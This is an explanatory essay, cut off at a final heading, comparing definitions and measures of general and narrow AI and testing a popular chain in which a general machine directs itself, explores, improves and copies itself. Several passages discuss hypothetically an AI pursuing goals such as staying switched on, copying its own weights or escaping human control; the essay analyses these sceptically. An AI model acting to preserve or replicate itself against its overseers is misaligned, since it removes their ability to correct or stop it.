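# General and narrow artificial intelligence: what separates them, whether a general mind needs a body, and whether it could explore, improve and copy itself

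## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that matches people across most or all kinds of cognitive task, including tasks new to it. Narrow AI, by contrast, works only within a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess or flagging suspicious card payments, and people must rebuild or retrain it before it can do anything else. A superintelligence would go beyond AGI and far exceed people in almost every cognitive domain. Several companies now say they aim to build an AGI, though they don't agree on what would count as one.

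A popular picture of AGI adds a story about what happens next. Once the machine can think for itself, it looks around, works out better technology and makes more of its own kind. That sounds like one prediction, but it contains five:

1. A machine is general.
2. It directs its own reasoning, choosing what to think about and what to aim for.
3. It explores the world around it.
4. It improves its technology, itself included.
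5. It copies itself.

People often attach a side premise, that such a machine would need a physical body.

Each step could fail even if the ones before it hold. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A later step can also hold without the earlier ones. A computer virus copies itself without having general intelligence, and a chess program can improve by playing against itself without learning to do anything besides play chess. Even if a machine has the ability to copy itself or explore, the claim that it would do so is about its goals and needs separate evidence.

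### Turing's machine in the countryside

The British mathematician Alan Turing set out a good part of this picture in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer twelve years earlier, and the first stored-program electronic computer ran its first program in 1948. The report was not published in his lifetime.

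Turing began by noting that engineers could already imitate any small part of a person. A microphone could serve as an ear and a television camera as an eye, and servo-mechanisms (motors that correct their own position) could balance the limbs of a remote-controlled robot. One way to build a thinking machine, then, was to replace a whole man part by part with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, all controlled by some sort of electronic brain. Turing expected the machine to be immense, even if the brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. To have a chance of finding things out for itself, it should "roam the countryside", and he thought this would put ordinary citizens in serious danger.

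Even with all this equipment, he added, the creature would have no contact with food, sex, sport and much else that interests people. He still thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it as too slow and impracticable.

Turing preferred a "brain" more or less without a body, with organs of sight, speech and hearing at most. He listed five subjects it could practise on: games like chess and poker, learning languages, translating them, cryptography and mathematics. He liked games and cryptography best because they need little contact with the outside world. A chess machine needs only eyes that can tell one position from another on a special board, and some way to announce its moves. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of the five, since it is the most human, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion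 to be feasible.

Programs with no limbs, and at first no senses, have since become fluent in dozens of languages, which complicates that last judgement, though whether they know what the words mean is still in dispute. Turing's doubts about giving a machine a body concerned cost, size and speed with the engineering of 1948. He conceded that a machine with a body was more likely to succeed, so either side of the later argument about bodies could quote him.

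He also expected the brain to need teaching. He described machines whose behaviour is largely undetermined at first, until a teacher shapes it with two signals. When such a machine is in a situation it has no rule for, it picks an action at random and records the choice as tentative. A "pleasure" signal makes the tentative entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erases them.

Turing also separated "discipline", the exact carrying out of orders, from what he called "initiative". Computers already had discipline, but he thought intelligence required initiative as well. He proposed that researchers find out what initiative consists of in people and then copy it in machines. The popular story tends to assume instead that initiative appears by itself once a machine is clever enough. Turing also doubted that a solitary explorer would get far, because he thought a man develops no intellectual power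 in isolation and needs some twenty years of absorbing other people's techniques before he can do a little research of his own.

### Where the term AGI came from

The roaming machine had no special name. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. "Artificial general intelligence" came in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for construction of goods atom by atom. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories, or military production run entirely by AI, would push rival states to arm first and strike first.

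He used the new term to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They need not resemble the brain or be conscious. He cared about whether they could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle.

This paper already contains the end of the popular chain. Gubrud pointed out that people could copy such a machine and its software without a 20-year education for each copy, and that only manufacturing capacity would limit the number of copies. He argued that human-level AI could work as an engineer to improve itself. He also noted that a fully automated production system is potentially self-replicating by definition, although one that relies on ordinary bulk manufacturing would replicate slowly.

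The middle of the chain is nearly absent. Governments own the automated war machine that worried him, and it "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance". He reported the view that machines would inevitably escape human control, but his case doesn't rest on it. So the first paper known to use the term AGI describes self-improvement and copying without a machine that sets its own aims or explores, and it is people who order the copies.

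The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI around 2002. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. Someone showed him Gubrud's article only some years later.

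Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google, and co-wrote its paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper dates his coinage to 2001 and confirms that he did not know of Gubrud's. It dates the book to 2007, while Goertzel dates it to 2005. It also quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition sound more like a theory of mind and less like a list of jobs.

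Under the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell and colleagues also quote, an AGI should be able to solve a variety of complex problems, including ones unknown to it at its creation. It should also have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", which Gubrud's definition does not require. Part of the second link then follows from the first by definition, because a machine without some control over itself would not count as an AGI. This does not follow under Gubrud's definition, so an argument that switches from one definition to the other can seem to prove that general machines direct themselves when it has only changed the meaning of the term.

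### General, superintelligent and "strong"

In the same year as Gubrud's paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) gave the usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open whether such an intellect would run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

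An AI system's breadth and its level of ability are separate measurements, so narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence don't belong on a single scale. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. This confusion matters when company executives announce that AGI has arrived, as some did in September 2026.

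On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026). In federal documents after that date, "super intelligence", written as two words, may therefore mean only ordinary AI software.

"Strong AI" is even more confusing, because it has two meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the idea that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things, rather than being a useful tool for studying minds. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil later used it for roughly what others call AGI. Goertzel avoided the phrase partly because of this clash and partly because it implied that existing systems, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, were "weak", which seemed unfair. Whether a machine has a mind in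 Searle's sense is a separate question from what it can do, which is what AGI refers to. A system could in principle do every job a person can without having any experiences, and a mouse may well have experiences though it can't do those jobs. None of the five links mentions consciousness, and the chain can be argued for or against without settling that question.

### Models, agents and harnesses

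Most current candidates for general intelligence are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Predicting the next word well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

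A model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that pass a check. The resulting weights are stored in files, which anyone with access and enough storage can copy.

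An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and observes the result. A language model by itself only produces text, so engineers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. To fix a faulty program, for example, the model writes a command to run the program's tests. The harness executes the command and pastes the error message into the model's input. The model then writes a correction, and the harness runs the tests again.

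A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and sometimes with people. The score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come with no instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

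Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The same ambiguity affects the popular chain, where "itself" could mean the model's weights alone or the whole system. A copy of the weights with no harness and no computer to run on can't do anything.

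### What each link would need

A general machine would have to do well on tasks its makers had not prepared it for, across most kinds of human thinking. A definition also needs a human standard for comparison, because matching the average adult is very different from matching the best specialist in every field.

In a modest sense, a machine is self-directed if it chooses its own steps towards a goal that a person gave it, as the agent with the faulty program does. The popular story depends on a more ambitious sense, in which the machine also chooses its goals. This would follow from generality only if becoming competent also gave a machine goals of its own, or if nearly any assignment made the same further goals worth pursuing, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on.

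A system needs both a motive and a means to explore. The motive might be a task that requires finding something out, or a reward that its designers attached to novelty itself. The means are ways to act, detect what changed and retain what it learned.

To improve its technology, the machine would have to do useful research, and it would need chips, electricity, laboratory time and usually somebody's permission. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described runaway improvement of this kind as an "intelligence explosion". For that to happen, each gain would also have to make the next one easier faster than the remaining problems get harder.

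Copying can mean that a program copies itself or that a machine builds another machine. A program must access its own weights, move them and find hardware that can run them. A machine that builds another must also obtain materials, parts and energy, and the more of these humans supply, the less independent the copying is. John von Neumann worked out the logic of this second kind of copying in the 1940s. In both cases something must cause the copying, whether an order, a goal that copies would serve or a flaw in training.

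The premise that a general mind needs a body would hold if some part of general competence could come only from physically sensing and acting, and not from text, recordings, simulations or remotely operated instruments. AGI would then depend on progress in robotics. Otherwise, a machine could become general without a body, though it would still need robots or cooperative people to build a physical copy of itself.

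## What separates general intelligence from narrow skill

Breadth and level of ability are separate measurements, so deciding whether a pocket calculator or an early language model came closer to AGI requires a rule for weighing breadth against level.

A score for both breadth and level would still leave out adaptability. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was the better player under the existing rules. If the organisers had changed the rules that morning, Kasparov would still have been a formidable opponent, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers rewrote it. The comparison comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to combine breadth, level and adaptability in a single equation.

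### One number for every environment

Legg and Hutter condensed about 70 published definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact, they describe every task as an exchange. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, exam or problem can take this form. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed repeatedly and the agent guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the agent does best by guessing one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

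The agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, and every environment caps that total at 1. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of these scores over all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the expected total reward, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies how the environment behaves. For a string, K is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a very short program can print it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no pattern for a program to exploit, so the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the string itself.

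Every extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everybody would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns behaves as intelligent people do, and the weighting raises its score for this. K measures how much it takes to describe an environment, not how hard the environment is. An elaborate world that gives the full reward whatever the agent does has a high K but is trivially easy.

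Suppose that only three environments exist, with K = 2, 3 and 4. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

| Agent | Score at K = 2 (weight 0.25) | Score at K = 3 (weight 0.125) | Score at K = 4 (weight 0.0625) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2625 |
| Specialist in the K = 4 task | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Specialist in the K = 2 task | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26875 |

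The generalist easily beats the agent that specialises in the most complex task, as it should. But it narrowly loses to the agent that specialises in the simplest task, even though that agent is nearly helpless at the other two. With equal weights, the generalist would average 0.6 and each specialist 0.4. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which can favour the narrower agent.

The full measure has infinitely many environments, which makes it much harder to score well with a single trick, but it still gives most of the weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a K of 100 or less, even though almost all environments have a higher K. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) also criticizes the weight on the simplest problems. It also questions whether more intelligent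 beings always do better than less intelligent ones as problems get more complex, since they might sometimes do worse.

Another weakness of K is that it depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter call the machine that runs the programs the reference machine. Switching reference machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. But even a two-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of four. If another language gave the three environments in the table K = 4, 3 and 2, the two specialists would swap scores without any change in what either can do. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change in this way and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine is simple.

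The measure does rank Deep Blue sensibly. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards. Nine times out of ten the program repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it outranks Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. People are harder to rank, but Legg and Hutter suspect that they might not score very high next to some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for input from human senses. A machine could therefore have a higher Υ than any human, yet fail at ordinary human work and so fall short of AGI, which is defined by comparison with people.

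Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. *Universal Intelligence* offers Υ as a definition and leaves the practical test to later work, which could estimate the sum by sampling environments.

The equation's most important feature for the popular story about AGI is that the goal comes from the environment, through the reward. The equation therefore doesn't cover agents that choose their own goals. Even the agent with the highest possible score would pursue whatever the reward tracks.

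An agent that explores can eventually earn more than one that settles early for a good reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples (which ignores the cap on total reward), an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and sticks with it. A second agent spends 80 turns exploring, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads 936 to 900. A competent agent explores only while there is something worth finding and enough time left to use it.

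### What a skill costs to acquire

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that a high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how the system achieved it. People have to learn chess, and they do so using abilities that also help with other tasks, so playing well is decent evidence of a person's general intelligence. Deep Blue won without those abilities, which researchers had once assumed a machine would need to play that well. They learned how to build a chess machine but very little about human thought.

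Chollet says developers can make a system skilled by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it an enormous amount of practice. He describes a simple table that stores situations with good responses and treats each new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited practice data, this table could master any video game, although it can barely generalise.

His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

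Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks. This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (whatever it has before it starts, including what its designers built in), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from anything it has met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses this as the speed of learning new skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the learning required.

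Suppose two programs reach the same score on the same unfamiliar task equally quickly. One started with 100 bits of relevant knowledge and used 100 bits of experience, while the other started with 1,000 bits of knowledge and used 1,000 bits of experience. On this account, the first program is ten times as intelligent as the second.

Chollet also grades systems by how well they handle new situations. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it. A classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing thousands of labelled ones has "local" generalisation. A system with "broad" generalisation could drive anywhere, or walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. "Extreme" generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he knew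 of it only in humans and possibly some other animals. He reserves "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of things that people deal with.

In his view, a fair test has to be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers can solve the problem themselves and put the answer in the program, and the test would measure their intelligence rather than the system's. He built a set of abstract puzzles called ARC on this principle, and ARC-AGI-3 is a descendant of it.

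Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about some of the resources that a measure of intelligence should count. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They wouldn't mind if an agent got its results from an impossibly large table of ready-made answers, provided that it succeeded across a wide range of environments. Their measure rewards fast learning, since a slow learner loses reward along the way, but it doesn't count how much the agent knew at the start or how much computing it uses. Chollet's account looks like the better guide to AGI on this point, because AGI includes tasks that are new to the machine, and in practice nobody can fill in a table of answers for problems that haven't come up yet.

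His definition leaves something out, though. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in questions and answers, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it. Legg and Hutter had earlier asked whether a young child, who adapts quickly but makes mistakes any adult would know to avoid, is more intelligent than an adult. A hospital choosing between a fast learner and an experienced surgeon would take the surgeon. A machine that learned slowly but knew most of what people know would be a poor AGI by Chollet's standard, but it would still be extremely useful.

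The definition is also hard to apply to language models. Their training data are so large that it's hard to tell how much relevant experience a model had before it was given a supposedly new task, and the measure can't be calculated without that figure. Chollet judged in 2019 that the deep learning systems of the day were local generalisers, much like his table of stored responses. Models now write poetry, summarise law and fix faulty programs without separate preparation for each, which is hard to reconcile with his judgement if it is extended to them. This doesn't refute his definition, because he warned that a system can gain skill from enormous amounts of training data without being more intelligent.

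### Who does the adapting

Another way to distinguish narrow systems from general ones is by how much human intervention they need. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls a system narrow in a given setting if a person has to change the system whenever the setting changes in a way that matters. A system that needs a hundred interventions is narrower than one that needs ten, regardless of how many things each can do. Kriuk counts most large language models as narrow because people have to rewrite their prompts, train them further or choose which documents they see.

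The book also proposes an index from 0 to 1:

α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings that people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number that a hand-built specialist needs, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, a system that needs 10 and performs 95% as well scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A system that needs none and performs half as well scores 0.5. The specialist scores 0 however well it performs, because it needs all 50 settings.

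A product can look self-sufficient from outside while engineers keep retraining it as conditions change. Benchmark scores don't measure that labour, and Kriuk is right to count it. However, the book is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how real systems would rank. Ten settings with obvious values may also take less effort than one that takes a month to get right. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers could game it by fixing the settings earlier, during training.

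A more serious problem is that the definition treats instructing a system much like rebuilding it. Counting prompts as interventions would make most people narrow too, since a new employee needs a briefing before each unfamiliar job. It would be fairer to count only retraining or re-engineering. By that standard, a language model that handles a new task after one plain sentence of instruction is much less narrow than Kriuk says.

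Kriuk also makes part of the popular story true by definition. An adaptive system, in the book's sense, changes its own settings, structure or way of learning to suit the task. A general system also forms its own goals. A general machine therefore modifies and directs itself by definition, much as an AGI has some control over itself by definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book. It is still an open question whether a machine that can do most human work would also modify and direct itself.

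### Whether any intelligence is general

These accounts all assume that one mind can be more general than another. The "no free lunch" theorems, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, seem to contradict that. They show that no method does better than any other, even blind guessing, when performance is averaged over every possible problem and all problems are equally likely.

Experience can't improve predictions if every possible future is equally likely. Suppose each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees two days and must predict the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. A forecaster who always expects the second day's weather to continue is right in four of them, and so is one who always expects it to change. Any other rule also succeeds half the time, because whatever happened on the first two days, the third is wet in one possible sequence and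 dry in the other.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, draw on these theorems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* to argue that AGI is the wrong goal. They say that no system could meet a definition of AGI that covers everything computable, because a system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. A system could meet a definition that covers only what humans can do, but in their view that definition isn't general, because humans aren't general either.

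Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it, since ordinary computer programs play far better than he does. That is a fair point about his level of skill, but it has little bearing on breadth, because Carlsen can also cook dinner and learn an unfamiliar card game, while the programs that beat him can't.

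The energy argument also has a gap, because it assumes that each task needs its own share of effort, while someone who learns to read has made progress on thousands of other tasks. The paper concedes that training on several tasks at once can help when they share an underlying structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. The theorems can't settle how often each happens, so that has to be found out by experiment.

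The usual reply to the theorems is that the world doesn't contain every possible problem in equal measure. If the only three-day sequences that ever occur are all wet or all dry, a forecaster who expects the weather to continue is always right. Legg and Hutter give this reply, since their measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. They accept that a similar theorem might still limit every agent that a computer could run, but they knew of none. Chollet likewise describes the universe, with its particular laws of physics, as a specialised environment.

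There are 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, so there are 2^1024 different rules for answering yes or no to each of them. Fewer than 2^100 programs are shorter than 100 bits, so almost none of these rules has a short description. For nearly all of them, learning some of the answers doesn't help with the rest, and no mind could be good at guessing them. It would be odd to call humans specialists because they fail at problems that contain nothing to learn.

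Humans do have limits on problems with plenty of structure, and Chollet gives better examples than Carlsen. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods, always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and can hardly solve them in four. They also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

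Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains, play basketball and swim across a lake, none of which the human body evolved to do, but could not survive on Venus. Human bodies and minds are both general within a limited range. He concludes that generality comes in degrees and makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and that an AGI good at every possible task is not a coherent aim. This criticism does not apply to an AGI meant to cover only the human range.

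In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X that "he's confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that brains "are in fact extremely general". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he argues that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that this is far from obvious, and that it misses the point even if it is true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

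Neither side's argument is conclusive. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop can compute anything computable, so this kind of generality can't be what makes people intelligent. Hassabis also needs to claim that brains can learn these things from a realistic amount of data, and idealised machines don't support that claim. But the "tiny sliver" objection is weak because, as the counting showed, almost everything outside the sliver is noise. Hassabis is right to distinguish general from universal intelligence, and the definition of AGI used here, which covers most human cognitive tasks and new ones of that kind, requires only general intelligence.

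Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Measuring only speed has the problem that Chollet tried to remove, because a system with a lot of relevant built-in knowledge will adapt quickly even if it isn't good at learning. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks count as useful.

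The paper argues against generality, but the target it proposes is very broad. A system would have to be able to adapt to beat people at every task they can do, including physical ones, which is more than matching them at most cognitive tasks. Once it had adapted, such a system would count as an AGI under most of the definitions the paper rejects, so much of the disagreement is about the word "general".

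The rest of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is a prediction about engineering. They expect a system built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry to do worse than specialists at each task, unless it develops specialised parts inside. Some large models already work somewhat like this, sending each input to a subset of their parameters. The paper cites this as evidence for specialisation, but users still have one system that does many things.

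They recommend building the strongest specialists and, where necessary, having engineers join them into larger systems. If general ability arrives that way, the "machine" at the start of the popular story would be a collection of programs that people had fitted together. It might well do most of what a person can, but it would be much less obvious which part was supposed to start exploring, or what exactly it would copy to reproduce itself.

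## How generality is tested against human abilities, and how current systems score

Most working definitions of AGI compare machines with people, which avoids the question of whether any mind is truly general. These definitions must still specify which abilities count, which people set the standard, how close a machine must come to them, and whether it needs a body. Four definitions are often used in arguments about current systems, and they differ so much that the same system can meet one but not another.

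### OpenAI's charter

According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition ties AGI to work that employers already measure and pay for. But "humans" could mean average workers or the best specialist in each job, and "most" could refer to jobs, working hours or wages.

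Suppose desk work earns 55% of a country's wages but takes up 45% of its working hours. A machine that outperformed people at all desk work but could do nothing else would count as an AGI if work were measured by wages, but not if it were measured by hours.

Whether the machine needs a body depends on the same choice. Much valuable work is physical, so a machine that did all of it would need hands or robots to control, while one that did only most of it might not. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious how badly machines handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of any task a person can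 do at a computer with an internet connection.

The charter also builds in autonomy. A machine that needed instructions at every step wouldn't qualify, however skilled it was.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a cruder threshold, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects that kind of test because narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also make large profits.

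### The Levels of AGI grid

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid for classifying AI systems, rather than a single threshold for general intelligence. The grid separates narrow systems from general ones and rates both on six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent system does at least as well as half of skilled adults, an Expert system at least as well as 90% and a Virtuoso system at least as well as 99%, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A chess program that no human can beat would be narrow and Superhuman.

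To count as general at a given level of performance, a system has to reach that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so it doesn't need a body. Morris and colleagues judged systems only by what they can do, not how they do it, and rated early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as "Emerging AGI".

With this grid, anyone who announces AGI has to name a level. But as Scientific American points out, the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to measure human skill. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still place the same model on different levels.

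### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They base their list of tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which comes from more than a century of factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers give many people many tests, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and infer an ability underlying each group.

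From the theory they derive ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. A system that scores 100 is an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
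| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Describe the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
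| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now dated. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page in August 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning account for 17 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked altogether in this assessment, account for another 10. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve. Both models lost four of the ten retrieval points because they invented facts. One test question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that there was no such campaign.

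Language models score zero on storage because their weights normally stay fixed during use, so nothing a model processes today is stored in them for tomorrow. The tests in this category require a system to remember yesterday's draft of a novel, or to format a balance sheet according to a standard that somebody explained earlier in the week. New office workers routinely remember this kind of information.

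The threshold is stricter than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. Many graduates would fall short because they can't hold a beat or rotate shapes in their heads. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. GPT-5's score therefore means that it earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that it did better than 57% of people, and different graders could award somewhat different scores.

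Hendrycks and colleagues don't require a system to have a body, and they leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or actuators. The closest they come to physical skill is a test of how quickly a system can move a mouse pointer, and a picture question about which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase.

### What the total hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero for storing new memories, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do.

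Another system that scores 9 out of 10 on every ability would also total 90. It is slightly worse than the first at nine abilities but, unlike the first, it can learn a colleague's name. The two have the same average because extra points in one ability make up for missing points in another.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would prevent this. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. It is 9 for the even system and 0 for the system with amnesia, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. But this is too harsh, since it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, although GPT-5 is obviously more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores, which seems right, since no single number can show both how much a system can do and where it fails.

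The total score doesn't affect whether a system counts as an AGI, because a system needs full marks on everything. But the total can mislead people who use it to judge how close a system is to AGI. If lasting memory turns out to be much harder to build than better mathematics, a system at 90% could still need more years of research than people would expect from its score.

Researchers call an uneven profile like GPT-5's "jagged". People's abilities are uneven too, but in a different way. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Someone who meets a person with perfect marks in calculus can reasonably assume that person will remember the meeting a week later, but can't assume the same of a model with perfect marks.

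Developers also patch the gaps in ways that make them harder to see, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". If a model can't remember last week's work, a developer can paste all of it into the model's input every time, using working memory in place of storage. This is slow and expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. To reduce invented facts, developers let the model search for documents before it answers. This improves the answers, but the model is no better at recalling what it learned in training and still has no lasting record of its own experience.

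### DeepMind's ten faculties

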